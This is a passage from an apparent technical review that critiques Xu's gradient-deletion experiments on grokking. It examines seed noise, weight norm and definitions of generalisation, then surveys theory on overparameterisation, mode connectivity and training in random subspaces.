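Xu reports another experiment on two-task networks that conflicts with the table. At a deletion strength of 0.25, which should mean removing 25%, the network with seed 42 generalised after 23,700 steps, compared with 13,900 without deletion. Across three seeds, deletion delayed generalisation by 70% to 140%. In the table, the network with seed 42 and the same weight decay did not grok within 50,000 steps when 25% was deleted.

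Xu gives the same formula for both experiments, so the difference probably comes from some detail of the set-up. The experiments could differ in the number of directions in the execution subspace, the weights it covers (only the attention weights in the single-task study), or the step at which deletion begins.

This conflict affects the central claim, because the network can only recover at 50% if it failed with less removed. If it generalises at step 23,700 with 25% removed and at step 36,850 with 50% removed, the delay grows with the deletion, as it did on single tasks. The 50% run may share its set-up with the earlier experiment and not with the rest of the series. The recovery would then come from combining two set-ups in one table. This is speculation, but repeating the whole series with a single script would settle it.

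### Adding tasks and removing parameters

Xu's conclusion is about the number of parameters, but the experiment varies the number of tasks, and the three-task network is slightly larger than the two-task one. A third task uses up some spare capacity, but it also changes several other things.

One possible explanation is that the tasks' gradients partly conflict. In the two-task network, the gradients of addition and multiplication had a cosine similarity of only 0.24–0.38 at this weight decay, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A third task adds another partly conflicting gradient to the shared weights, which could make training brittle even in a network with plenty of parameters. It also adds another term to the loss, so Xu's limit on the gradient's length may apply more often. A three-task run also has one more way to fail, because every task has to generalise for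 the run to succeed.

It is also unclear whether a third task uses up much of the surplus. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, studied grokking on modular arithmetic in a transformer with 11,856 parameters, about a twenty-fifth the size of Xu's two-task network. The comparison is loose because the training data such a network needs depends on the modulus. Still, if a network that small can learn one operation, a network with 315,000 parameters may have many to spare after learning three.

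Verma (2026) notes in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* that Xu kept the model size fixed. Verma varied size and weight decay together, and estimated how much weight decay a transformer needs before it starts to grok on modular arithmetic. The estimates for networks of 0.82 million and 19 million parameters had overlapping confidence intervals, so a 23-fold increase in size made no clear difference to this threshold. Verma did not remove any gradient, and a larger network might still cope better with an ablation, but the result gives no reason to assume that size makes grokking more robust in general.

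A direct test would keep the tasks fixed and change the width of the shared layers. If Xu is right, a wider three-task network should recover at 50%, and a narrow enough two-task network should not.

### One run per entry

Unablated networks vary so much from seed to seed that single runs are hard to compare. At a weight decay of 1.0, Xu's three-task networks learned addition after 30,500, 19,000 and 13,900 steps with three seeds. The slowest took 2.2 times as long as the fastest, and a 7% deletion delayed addition by the same factor. The two-task networks varied less, but still ranged from about 9,700 to 16,100 steps.

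Xu gives two different baselines for the three-task network with seed 42, although runs with the same seed start from the same weights and so should vary less. Addition takes 30,500 steps in the main comparison of weight decays and 25,600 in the ablation series, a gap much larger than the 100 or 200 steps between saved checkpoints. Measured against the higher baseline, a 1% deletion delays addition by 15% instead of 37%. Either the two set-ups differ, or training magnifies tiny numerical differences until runs with the same seed diverge widely. In the second case, every entry in the table is similarly uncertain.

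Both series are uneven, which also suggests noise. In the two-task network, the first three percentage points of deletion added 4,050, 2,950 and 2,350 steps. The next two added an average of 6,750 each, and the last two an average of 2,800 each. In the three-task network, the delay fell between 2% and 5% deletion, then more than doubled at 7%. Xu suggests that the tasks' transverse gradients interact in complex ways, but ordinary variation between runs would also produce such a pattern.

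Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, put the variation between runs with the same settings at about 20%, so a single run with a 27% or 29% delay is weak evidence of an effect. Networks can also fail to generalise without any ablation. When Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, trained small transformers with AdamW at a low learning rate, one of four seeds did not generalise within the training budget. Chance alone is unlikely to explain six failures out of six at deletions of 10–25%, but it could easily explain the order of two neighbouring entries.

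This is why Ootani measures grokking as a rate over many seeds. For Xu's experiment, the useful figure would be the share of seeds that generalise at each deletion fraction. If 8 of 10 two-task runs succeeded at 50% and only 1 of 10 at 25%, the recovery would be well established. With one run at each fraction, the recovery may reflect a lucky run at 50%.

The fine-grained series also has no random-subspace control. In the separate experiment at strength 0.25, random directions caused no delay, which is good evidence that the choice of directions matters at that strength. A control at 1% would show whether the 4,050-step delay comes from the chosen directions or would follow any disturbance of the run.

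### How much of the gradient is transverse?

Xu concludes that grokking depends on transverse updates that make up less than 1% of the gradient's variance. But that figure appears to describe the weights' trajectory rather than the gradient. In the two-task networks, the k* directions needed to rebuild the solution hold 99.2–99.9% of the variance of the weights' movement away from their starting point, which leaves less than 1% for all other directions.

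A parameter's share of the squared length of the updates can differ greatly from its share of the squared distance from the start, because movements in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a network has two parameters and trains for 100 steps. The first parameter moves by +1 at every step, and the second alternates between +1 and −1. Each accounts for half of the squared length of the updates. But the first ends up 100 units from its start, while the second never gets further than 1 unit away. Summed over all 100 positions, the second accounts for only about 0.015% of the squared distance from the start.

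Gradients from small random batches also fluctuate from step to step, and most of the fluctuation cancels out over time. The execution subspace contains only a few of the network's roughly 300,000 dimensions, so the transverse share of a typical gradient is probably far above 1%. Dividing the squared length of the transverse part by that of the whole gradient gives this share at each step.

The finding is less surprising if the component makes up most of the gradient, because removing 10% of it is then a much larger intervention than if it made up less than 1%. The deletion could still affect grokking, but it would not show that learning depends on a rare and barely detectable signal.

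### Weight norm as another cause of delay

A deletion might also delay grokking by changing the weight norm, which is the overall length of the weight vector. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, trained networks with one hidden layer on modular addition and rescaled their weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. Raising that value by 15% made grokking take 3.4 times as long, with 12 seeds for each setting. For addition modulo 97, the median rose from 1,775 to 6,050 steps. This delay is larger than any in Xu's table, and it came from changing only the size of the weights.

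Truong then looked for the cause of the extra delay. Larger weights produce larger logits, the raw scores a network gives to the possible answers. Under cross-entropy, large logits put nearly all the probability on the correct training answers, which leaves very little gradient to learn from. To separate the effect of logit size from that of weight size, Truong kept the weight norm 15% higher but divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Returning the logits to their usual scale removed 83% of the extra delay for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97. The time needed to memorise the training examples hardly changed, so the effect was specific to the delay before generalisation.

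Xu's deletions could act through the same mechanism. If Adam turns a deletion into a stronger push along the execution subspace, the weights may move further in those directions. The leading direction holds most of the trajectory's variance, and Xu associates it with memorisation, so a stronger push along it could raise both the norm and the logits. Deleting random directions would have almost no such effect, so the random-subspace control is not enough to distinguish this explanation from Xu's.

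A small change in norm would be enough. On the exponential curve that Truong fits, a 29% delay corresponds to a norm about 3–4% higher. That exact figure may not apply to Xu's transformers, because they normalise their activations inside each layer, which weakens the link between the size of the weights and the logits. Truong did see the same effect in a transformer without this normalisation, where a 15% higher norm raised the median from about 1,240 to 16,100 steps. It is unclear whether a 1% deletion, which strengthens the push by only 1%, can shift the norm by several per cent.

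Truong and colleagues treat the delay as the time that weight decay needs to shrink the weights to a critical size:

delay ≈ log(V(mem) / V*) / (2κηλ)

V(mem) is the squared norm when the network has memorised its training examples, and V* is the squared norm at which it generalises. The learning rate is η, the decay coefficient is λ, and κ is a correction for AdamW, measured at about 0.25 in the one-layer transformers. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1.0, the squared norm takes roughly 3,100 steps to fall from about 11,900 to 2,500. With κ and V* set from one configuration, the formula predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%. According to the formula, a deletion that made the norm shrink at a third of its usual speed would triple the delay without closing any route.

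They also froze the norm after memorisation, or switched off weight decay at that point, which prevented grokking in all six runs, while three untouched runs generalised. In the six failures, the weight vector had turned only about 12 degrees from its direction at memorisation, compared with about 47 degrees in runs that generalised. So a network has to change the direction of its weights as well as their size. This is compatible with Xu's view that the network needs to move in particular directions, although those may not be Xu's transverse directions.

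A first step would be to record the weight norm and logit scale in the ablated runs. A stronger test would hold both at their baseline values while deleting the gradient. Verma used a similar control in a different experiment. Resetting some attention heads (the units that route information between positions) changed how the heads later specialised, but a matched limit on the weight norm did not. Verma could therefore attribute the change to the heads' structure rather than the size of the weights.

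### When does a network count as having generalised?

The way experimenters date grokking can also reverse a comparison. Wang studied Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across the directions of a weight matrix. Muon normally does this in five rounds of calculation, and Wang also tried a version with one. Over eight seeds, the one-round version first reached 95% held-out accuracy after 1,395 steps on average, compared with 1,750 for standard Muon. But in six of the eight runs, the one-round version's accuracy later collapsed, to as low as 23–38%. Wang therefore also recorded the step after which accuracy stayed above 95% for the rest of the run. By this measure, the one-round version took 3,800 steps, while standard Muon still took 1,750.

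AdamW, the optimiser in Xu's experiments, showed the same weakness. It first crossed the threshold after about 2,400 steps but stayed above it only from about step 4,900. Networks can also lose the solution much later. Verma trained five networks for 20,000 epochs at a weight decay of 1.0, and only three kept their accuracy to the end.

Xu usually requires three checks in a row at 98%, which guards against brief crossings. For the ablation series, however, Xu defines failure only as not reaching 90%, and reports when each task first reached that level. A network that reached 90% at step 36,850 and then fell back could therefore count as a recovery. The full accuracy curve for the 50% run would show whether this happened. A stricter definition could also change the order of the successful runs, but the runs at 10–25% would still be failures because they never reached 90%.

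### The best case for spare routes

Some of the evidence still supports Xu's interpretation. In the run at 50%, both tasks reached 90% well inside the budget and within 100 steps of each other, so at least one network could learn both operations with half of its transverse gradient missing. The random-subspace control at 25% shows that the chosen directions matter. The wider pattern also fits Xu's interpretation. Single-task networks tolerate a 75% deletion, the two-task network fails at some fractions but succeeds at 50%, and the three-task network has no reported success above 7%. Networks with less spare capacity seem to tolerate less deletion, although the set-ups may not be identical.

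In the abstract, Xu says only that the partial recovery suggests redundant manifolds. Xu also limits the 10% threshold to the conditions tested, and the ablation series used only one seed and one weight decay. Xu makes a stronger claim in the section on overparameterisation, concluding that it "enhances learning by generating redundant center manifolds". The data support at most the more cautious claim. Alternative routes could explain the results, but so could slow learning, differences between set-ups, changes in weight norm or chance.

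The most direct test would be to train the network from the same weights with and without the 50% deletion, and measure how much of the ablated run's movement lies in the ordinary run's execution subspace. A large share would mean that the network had followed much the same route more slowly. If the share were small, that would point to a new route, provided that two ordinary runs with different batch orders overlapped much more than these two did.

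## Why might extra parameters open more routes to a solution?

There are general reasons to expect extra parameters to help, regardless of what happened in Xu's runs. They are easiest to see in linear regression, where we can work out exactly when a solution survives an ablation. A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of an example's features, and its P parameters are the weights. As before, N training examples give N equations, and if these are independent, the solutions form a flat set with P − N dimensions.

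Suppose an experimenter freezes k random directions, so that the parameters can no longer move along them. Each frozen direction adds one more equation, because the parameters must keep their starting value along it. Random directions almost never duplicate each other or the data, so the model can still fit its examples as long as

P − k ≥ N

With four examples, a model with 10 parameters can lose six random directions, while a model with 5 parameters can lose only one.

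Gradient descent will find one of the remaining solutions, because the squared error of a linear model has no false minima. But it may take much longer. If the features are random numbers, the slowest part of the error shrinks at a rate roughly proportional to (√M − √N)², where M = P − k is the number of directions left. With 50 examples and 100 parameters, freezing 40 directions cuts this rate by a factor of about 19, so a run limited to a small number of steps might well end before reaching a solution.

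### Random and targeted removal

Whether a model can still reach a solution after an experimenter freezes one direction depends on the direction as well as the number of parameters. Suppose a model predicts a + b + c for its only training example, and the right answer is 3. All three parameters start at zero. If only a is frozen, b and c can still add up to 3. Freezing the direction (1, 1, 1) keeps the sum at zero, so the model can never learn the answer. The same happens to a model that adds up a thousand parameters if the all-ones direction is frozen, even though it can still move in 999 other directions.

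The direction (1, 1, 1) is the example's list of features, or data row. With N examples, the vulnerable directions are all the combinations of their data rows, which span N dimensions. Every solution has the same component along such a direction, so freezing that component at any other value removes every solution, however large P is.

The gradient of the squared error is a sum of data rows weighted by the errors, so it also lies entirely within the span of those rows. Freezing a direction at right angles to the span therefore doesn't affect gradient descent. Extra parameters protect a linear model from random removal because a random direction lies mostly outside the span, with on average only N/P of its squared length inside. They don't protect the model when an experimenter finds the directions an ordinary run used and removes those.

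### The set of solutions in a nonlinear network

A neural network's solution set is usually curved, but its dimension can still follow the same count. Cooper proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that the points of zero loss form a smooth surface with P − N dimensions, or P − cN for a network with c outputs. The proof assumes a squared-error loss, more parameters than equations, and a smooth activation function (the function each neuron applies to its input). It may also require an arbitrarily small change to the training data.

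At a typical point on this surface, the loss curves upwards in N directions and is flat, to second order, in the other P − N. A network therefore resembles the linear model close to a solution, with a limited number of directions that matter and many that do not, but the resemblance can fail further away. Suppose two parameters must satisfy a² + b² = 1. The solutions form a circle, which has the expected single dimension. Freezing a at 0.5 leaves two solutions, but freezing it at 2 leaves none, even though the numbers of parameters and equations are the same in both cases. A third parameter can help here too. If the equation becomes a² + b² − c² = 1, there are solutions with a = 2.

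The theorem also allows the surface to be empty. Cooper showed that solutions exist when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, which is far wider than most networks in use. A follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), conjectures that solutions exist at much smaller widths. The theorem does not apply to Xu's single-task networks, because they have fewer parameters than equations and their cross-entropy loss never reaches exactly zero.

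Whether a solution exists can depend more on where a network's parameters are than on how many it has. In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) considered the task of telling which of two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space a point belongs to. They proved that a plain feedforward network with three neurons per layer cannot do this perfectly if its activation function never switches between rising and falling. ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, is one such function. Adding more layers of this width does not help, however many parameters they contain. Widening the layers does help, because the network can then pull the rings apart through an extra dimension. Adding connections that skip a layer also helps.

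### Copied neurons

Extra neurons turn a single solution into a continuous family of solutions. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron has incoming weights from the input and an outgoing weight to the output. An experimenter can add a neuron without changing any output by copying an existing neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weight between the two neurons in any proportion. Alternatively, the new neuron can have an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weights.

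Copying can also join solutions that were separate. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's outputs. A solution with 4 hidden neurons therefore has 24 equivalent versions, and one with 10 has about 3.6 million. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out that this symmetry multiplies the solutions without connecting them.

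Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, illustrate how a spare neuron connects them. Their example is XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Two hidden neurons, A and B, are enough to solve it, but they cannot gradually exchange roles without the network getting at least one case wrong on the way. With a third neuron, C, whose outgoing weight starts at zero, the exchange works:

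1. Change C's incoming weights to match B's, then shift B's outgoing weight to C.
2. B no longer affects the output, so change its incoming weights to match A's, then shift A's outgoing weight to B.
3. A is now free, so change its incoming weights to match C's, then shift C's outgoing weight to A.

A and B have now swapped roles, C is idle again, and the outputs never changed.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved a general version in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. Suppose the smallest network that can reach zero loss has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons. Adding one neuron to each hidden layer then joins all the reorderings into a single connected set. If the smallest network has one hidden layer of three neurons, its 6 isolated solutions become 60 flat pieces that meet each other. The proof requires a smooth activation function,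 which excludes ReLU. To show that the connected set contains every solution, they also had to assume unlimited data covering all possible inputs and a condition on the activation function that common choices such as the sigmoid do not meet.

They also examined what trained networks do with their extra neurons. A "teacher" network with 4 hidden neurons generated the data, and 50 "student" networks with 10 hidden neurons learned from it. All 50 students fitted the teacher almost perfectly. Each of their 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a group whose outgoing weights added up to zero, so the experimenters could have reduced every student to 4 neurons.

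Deleting a neuron without adjusting the remaining weights could still have harmed the students' performance. If two copies each carry half of an outgoing weight, deleting one halves their joint contribution, and nothing in the forward pass doubles the other's weight. Someone has to transfer the weight, or further training has to relearn it. Spare neurons can therefore make solutions easier to reach without enabling the finished network to compensate for a deletion.

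### Turning bad minima into saddle points

Extra neurons can also remove local minima where training can get stuck. At a local minimum, no small step lowers the loss, even if much better solutions exist elsewhere. At a saddle point, the gradient is also zero, but the loss falls in at least one direction, so training can escape.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, studied student and teacher networks that output the sum of their ReLU neurons' outputs. In earlier experiments by Safran and Shamir, gradient descent often got stuck when the student had as many neurons as the teacher. It got stuck much less often when the student had one extra neuron, and never when it had two extra neurons in networks of up to 20 neurons.

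Safran and colleagues explain this by taking a student network stuck at a bad minimum and splitting one neuron into two smaller ones that point the same way and add up to the original. The network's outputs stay the same, but the two new neurons can now move in opposite directions. The researchers prove that, for at least one neuron, this split turns the minimum into a saddle point.

The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The inputs follow a bell curve, the teacher's weight vectors are at right angles to each other and equal in length, and the loss is an average over all possible inputs instead of a finite training set. The student at the bad minimum has no more neurons than the teacher, and the combined length of its weight vectors must not exceed a certain bound. Safran and colleagues could not prove that every bad minimum satisfies this bound, but all those they found did, in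 at least 500 runs for each network size from 6 to 100 neurons. In these cases, splitting any one of the neurons produced a saddle point. The theorem does not rule out new bad minima in the larger network, although the earlier experiments suggest that they are rare.

Saddle points can still slow training. Şimşek and colleagues counted the flat pieces of the solution set and the regions of saddle points that a wide network inherits from narrower ones. With few extra neurons, the saddle regions outnumber the pieces of the solution set. If the smallest sufficient network has 30 hidden neurons and the actual one has 31, their formulas give 6.6 saddle regions for every piece of the solution set, counting only those that come from a single minimum of a 29-neuron network. With 300 neurons, the ratio drops below 0.0001.

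Their experiments fit this pattern. Students with 5 hidden neurons matched a 4-neuron teacher from only some of 50 random starts, while students with 45 neurons did so consistently. The count of regions suggests that a network with only slightly more neurons than it needs may often fail to reach a solution in time, even if its solutions form a connected set. The count doesn't give the probability of getting stuck, because some regions attract many more runs than others.

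### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Large networks show a similar connectedness in practice, which researchers call mode connectivity. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts. Halfway along the straight line between the weights of two networks, the error on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, was as high as 90%, which is no better than guessing. They then joined the networks by a path with a single bend and trained the position of the bend to keep the loss low. Training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the resulting paths.

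Two searches between the same pair of networks found different paths, with bends 29.6 units apart, while the networks themselves were 50 units apart. Averaging the predictions of two networks from well-separated points on a path gave a lower error than either end network alone, so the two averaged networks must have made different mistakes. The paths therefore did not pass only through equivalent versions of one network, as happened in the XOR exchange.

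Draxler and colleagues found similar paths with a different search method and measured how far the loss rose along them. In a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10, the training loss rose from 0.0008 to at most 0.0046, and the test error from 5.6% to 6.0%. They attribute the low barriers to spare capacity, because when one parameter changes slightly, the many others can adjust to make up for it. This adjustment takes further optimisation, so it is closer to relearning than to compensation, as this report uses those terms.

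They also conclude that barriers shrink as networks get deeper and wider. Their figures support this more clearly for depth than for width. In networks with one convolutional layer, going from 12 to 96 channels lowered the barrier from 0.095 to 0.058 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same change lowered it only from 0.286 to 0.276. The widths in between had slightly higher barriers there than 12 or 96 channels did.

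Mode connectivity concerns paths between finished solutions, whereas the channels Xu hypothesises lead from a memorising state to one that generalises. A network can have a wide, connected region of solutions and still have only one practical route into it.

### Networks that work with half their units

Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, connected these paths to ablation. They call a solution dropout-stable if there is at least one way to remove half the units in its hidden layers and scale up the outputs of the rest so that the network still works. They proved that any two dropout-stable solutions are joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds that of the worse solution by more than the increase caused by removing the units.

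The proof uses the freed half of the network as working space. The first steps gradually switch off the half of network A that it can do without and write the working half of network B into the idle units. The next step shifts the output weights from A's half to B's half. During this shift the output is a mixture of the two networks' outputs, and for the usual losses a mixture is never worse than the worse of the two. The last steps move B's units to their proper places and switch B's other half back on.

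Width alone does not guarantee a low-loss path between solutions. For a student network of any width, Kuditipudi and colleagues used a two-neuron teacher to construct a dataset on which some of the student's perfect solutions have no low-loss path between them. This result is consistent with the theorem on joined reorderings, which assumes a smooth activation function and, for its claim about every solution, unlimited data. But it means that any general explanation must take into account which solutions training tends to find.

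Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019) gave part of the explanation in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that if M neurons remain after a deletion, the loss changes by at most an amount proportional to √(log M / M), plus a term that vanishes for small learning rates. This bound hardly depends on the original number of neurons. It is about 3.3 times as large for a network that keeps 400 of 800 neurons as for one that keeps 6,400 of 12,800. They also proved a similar bound on how much the loss rises along a path between two solutions.

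This result holds for any set of neurons chosen without looking at the trained network, so it applies more closely to random ablation than to targeted ablation. It assumes that training uses each example only once and takes small steps. Its constant grows exponentially with the length of training. For deeper networks, the proof also keeps the first and last layers fixed.

In experiments under more ordinary conditions, Shevchenko and Mondelli removed half the neurons from every hidden layer and rescaled the rest. With 3,200 neurons per layer, the error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, rose from under 2% to about 3%. With 12,800, it rose by only 0.35 percentage points. At that larger width, the error rose by 1 point in their main CIFAR-10 model and by 3.6 points in a network with one more layer, so the width needed depends on the network's depth.

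Networks of more moderate width can fail this test and still have low-loss paths between them. Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021), in *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, found examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their theorem requires keeping at least half of the units in a layer but allows retraining the layers above, instead of only rescaling them. The result then depends on whether the remaining units still carry enough information for a smaller network to solve the task.

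Retraining also reduces the width the theory requires. Earlier proofs that all solutions connect required one layer with more neurons than training examples, or 50,001 neurons for 50,000 images. For ten classes, the condition of Nguyen and colleagues is about 2,800 neurons in each of the last two hidden layers, although it covers only certain pairs of solutions and makes further assumptions about their features. A low-loss path may therefore only show that someone could retrain what is left after deletion, so it is not evidence that the network can withstand the deletion itself.

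### Solutions that memorise and solutions that generalise

Most of these results concern the training loss, or assume unlimited data so that training and test loss are the same. The difference between the two is crucial for grokking, because extra parameters add ways to memorise as well as ways to generalise.

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) separates the two in a linear model by sorting the directions in parameter space into three groups. Fit directions, which span the data rows, change the predictions on training examples. Directions in the "grokking subspace" change the predictions only on unseen examples, and the remaining directions change no predictions. Once the model fits its training data, the gradient is close to zero in every direction. Along the grokking subspace it is zero throughout training, so only weight decay moves the parameters there, slowly shrinking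 the part of the starting weights that lies in that subspace.

For gradient descent with momentum β, learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, Kim derives a delay of about

(1 − β) / (ηλ) × log(starting size / final size)

where the sizes are those of the component in the grokking subspace. In a small synthetic model, changing the starting size without altering any training prediction shifted the delay by the expected amount. In a network trained on modular addition, the delay grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ).

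In this linear model, the effect of an ablation depends on whether it removes only the gradient or stops the parameters from moving at all. Removing the gradient along the grokking subspace would have no effect, because the gradient there is already zero. Freezing the parameters along that subspace, so that even weight decay could not move them, would prevent the late improvement entirely.

Xu's partial deletion would not slow this late phase under plain gradient descent, because decay alone sets the phase's pace at any deletion fraction below 1. The deletion would only change which solution the weights converge to, and the new one might generalise better or worse.

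In Xu's networks, even small deletions coincided with long delays. If the deletions caused the delays, either this change of solution was important or the linear model leaves out something essential. Kim lists several things the model omits, including optimisers such as Adam and the learning of new features, and both apply to Xu's transformers.

### From solutions to training runs

None of these theorems shows that gradient descent will find another route within a given number of steps or after a particular ablation. Kuditipudi and colleagues warn that even if the set of solutions is fully connected, a local search may not find one efficiently. Some proofs guarantee that gradient descent reaches zero training loss, but they concern extremely wide networks trained with unmodified gradients.

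An ablation may also block routes that are open in the intact network. For example, exchanging A and B through C requires the weights to move in specific directions, which may be impossible if some weights are frozen. As in the linear case, having more solutions makes it more likely that some remain reachable, but nobody has proved this for a network that loses part of its gradient.

The number of solutions also cannot explain why Xu's two-task network failed at deletions of 10–25% but succeeded at 50%, because partial deletion does not remove any solutions. Any explanation has to involve which solutions training moves towards and how quickly.

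Teacher–student networks would suit an experiment on this, because the experimenter knows how many neurons the task needs. One could train students with 5, 10 and 45 hidden neurons on data from a 4-neuron teacher, freeze the same share of randomly chosen directions in each, and count how many of 50 starts succeed. The narrowest students often fail even without an ablation, so the experiment should compare how far the ablation lowers each success rate. A second series could freeze the directions that each student used most in an ordinary run. The linear model suggests that extra width might not help at all in that case.

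## Can a network learn when most directions are closed to it?

A linear model can lose all but N of its directions and still fit N examples, as long as the lost directions are random. Several groups have tried something similar on real networks by training them only along a few randomly chosen directions.

### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, write a network's D parameters as

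θ = θ₀ + Az

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights, z is a list of d numbers that all start at zero, and A is a fixed random matrix that turns z into a change to all D weights. Training adjusts only z, so the network can move in d directions and the other D − d stay closed. Under plain gradient descent, this is much the same as Xu's ablation with a random subspace and a deletion fraction of 1. Under Adam, it is a cleaner experiment than Xu's because the optimiser works on z, so neither Adam's updates nor weight decay can change the weights along the closed directions.

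Li and colleagues raised d until the network reached 90% of the accuracy achieved by ordinary training, and called this value the intrinsic dimension. They first checked the method on a toy problem with 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, where each group had to add up to a given total. The ten totals impose ten constraints, and training first succeeded at d = 10.

A network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on MNIST, had an intrinsic dimension of about 750. The network has 199,210 parameters, so it could learn with 99.6% of its directions closed. LeNet, a small convolutional network with 44,426 parameters, had an intrinsic dimension of about 290.

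These runs are better evidence of alternative routes than anything in Xu's ablation series. A random subspace of 750 dimensions contains, on average, only 0.4% of the squared length of the change that ordinary training makes. The network therefore cannot follow its usual path more slowly and has to end up at different weights. Two random subspaces of this size almost never share any point except the starting weights, so each new draw of A leads to a different solution. Li and colleagues found that accuracy varied little between draws, so such solutions must be very common.

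The 90% threshold makes the result look stronger than it is. Matching the full accuracy of a well-tuned network sometimes took nearly as many dimensions as the network had parameters. Even at 90%, a network with 1.25 million parameters needed more than 500,000 dimensions on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

The number of dimensions a network needs depends on the task as well as the network. A network with 959,610 parameters needed about 750 dimensions to learn the real MNIST labels, but 190,000 to memorise random labels for the same 50,000 images. That is 3.8 dimensions per label, and smaller sets of images needed more per label. Memorising leaves a network with far less spare capacity than learning a rule does, even with the same number of parameters.

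### Do larger networks need fewer open directions?

Li and colleagues also trained 20 networks on MNIST, with one to five hidden layers and 50 to 400 neurons per layer. The number of parameters varied by a factor of 24.1, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that variation may be noise. Larger networks needed about as many open directions as small ones, so they could still learn with many more directions closed.

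Whether this counts as greater tolerance depends on whether the experimenter fixes the fraction of directions closed or the number left open. The smallest of the 20 networks has 39,760 parameters. Closing 99% of its directions at random would leave about 400, fewer than it needs. The largest network would keep about 9,600, more than enough. But if the experimenter always left 16 directions open, as Xu did, a larger network would have little or no advantage.

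Extra parameters can help a network learn even when they cannot change independently. Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small fully connected networks with every parameter free to change. At most levels of accuracy, a small network needed more parameters than the number of open directions a large network needed. This may be because moving along a single direction in a large network changes thousands of weights at once. The gap was smaller for convolutional networks.

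Li and colleagues concluded that every added parameter adds one dimension to the set of solutions. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes by a Generalized Notion* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) shows that the dimension of this set does not by itself determine the intrinsic dimension, defined as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane is certain to meet the set. For a flat set, the intrinsic dimension is D, the number of parameters, minus the dimension of the set. For a set of limited extent, it is D itself, however many dimensions the set has, because a plane of lower dimension can always miss it. For example, a random line across a page often misses a circle drawn there.

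This matters for grokking because weight decay favours solutions with small weights, which occupy a limited region. Under the strict definition, a network restricted to these solutions would need every direction open. Araya and colleagues suggest relaxing the definition by accepting a small chance of failure or a slightly higher loss, which the 90% threshold already does implicitly.

### A better start needs fewer directions

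Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, measured how often training in a random d-dimensional subspace reaches a target loss. As d increased, the success rate jumped from near zero to near one over a narrow range. They call the value of d at which 90% of runs succeed the threshold training dimension. The threshold was higher for lower target losses. Training the whole network for 4 to 16 steps before restricting it to a subspace lowered the threshold for high accuracies.

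Their explanation is geometric. From the starting weights, the region of low loss fills part of the view in every direction, and a random subspace is more likely to hit it if it looks large. The threshold is then

d* = D − (local angular dimension)

where the local angular dimension measures how large the region looks. For a bowl-shaped loss, each direction contributes at least roughly

r² / (R² + r²), where r = √(2ε/λ)

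to this dimension. R is the distance from the start to the minimum, ε is the target loss, and λ is the curvature along the direction.

A nearly flat direction has a large r and contributes almost 1 to the local angular dimension, while a steep direction contributes almost nothing. With 1,000 parameters and only ten steep directions, the threshold is about 10. Adding a parameter that creates another flat direction raises both D and the local angular dimension by one, so the threshold does not change. This would explain the results on networks of different sizes. But a moderately curved direction contributes less than 1, so adding a parameter that creates one could raise the threshold. Starting closer to the minimum makes R smaller, so every direction contributes more and the threshold falls.

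Pretrained language models are an extreme case of a good starting point. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of text, to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. They reached 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning by adjusting only 200 numbers, randomly projected onto all the weights. Larger models tended to need fewer of these numbers than smaller ones after the same number of pretraining updates.

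Taken alone, this would support spare capacity more strongly than the MNIST result, where larger networks needed about the same number. But a larger model may also learn more from each pretraining update and begin fine-tuning closer to a solution, and the comparison does not separate this effect from that of having more parameters. Singh, He and colleagues (2024) saw a similar benefit from earlier training in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*. They trained an image classifier normally for a period, then trained only the scalar parameters of its normalisation layers, and it performed as well as when they trained everything.

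A network does not always need good starting weights to learn in a small subspace. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that networks learning to solve differential equations, starting from ordinary random weights, reached the same loss in a random 10-dimensional subspace as they did without any restriction. Training took longer in the subspace, but sped up as the number of dimensions rose. An experimenter who stopped training early could have wrongly concluded that the restricted networks were unable to reach that loss.

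### Choosing which directions stay open

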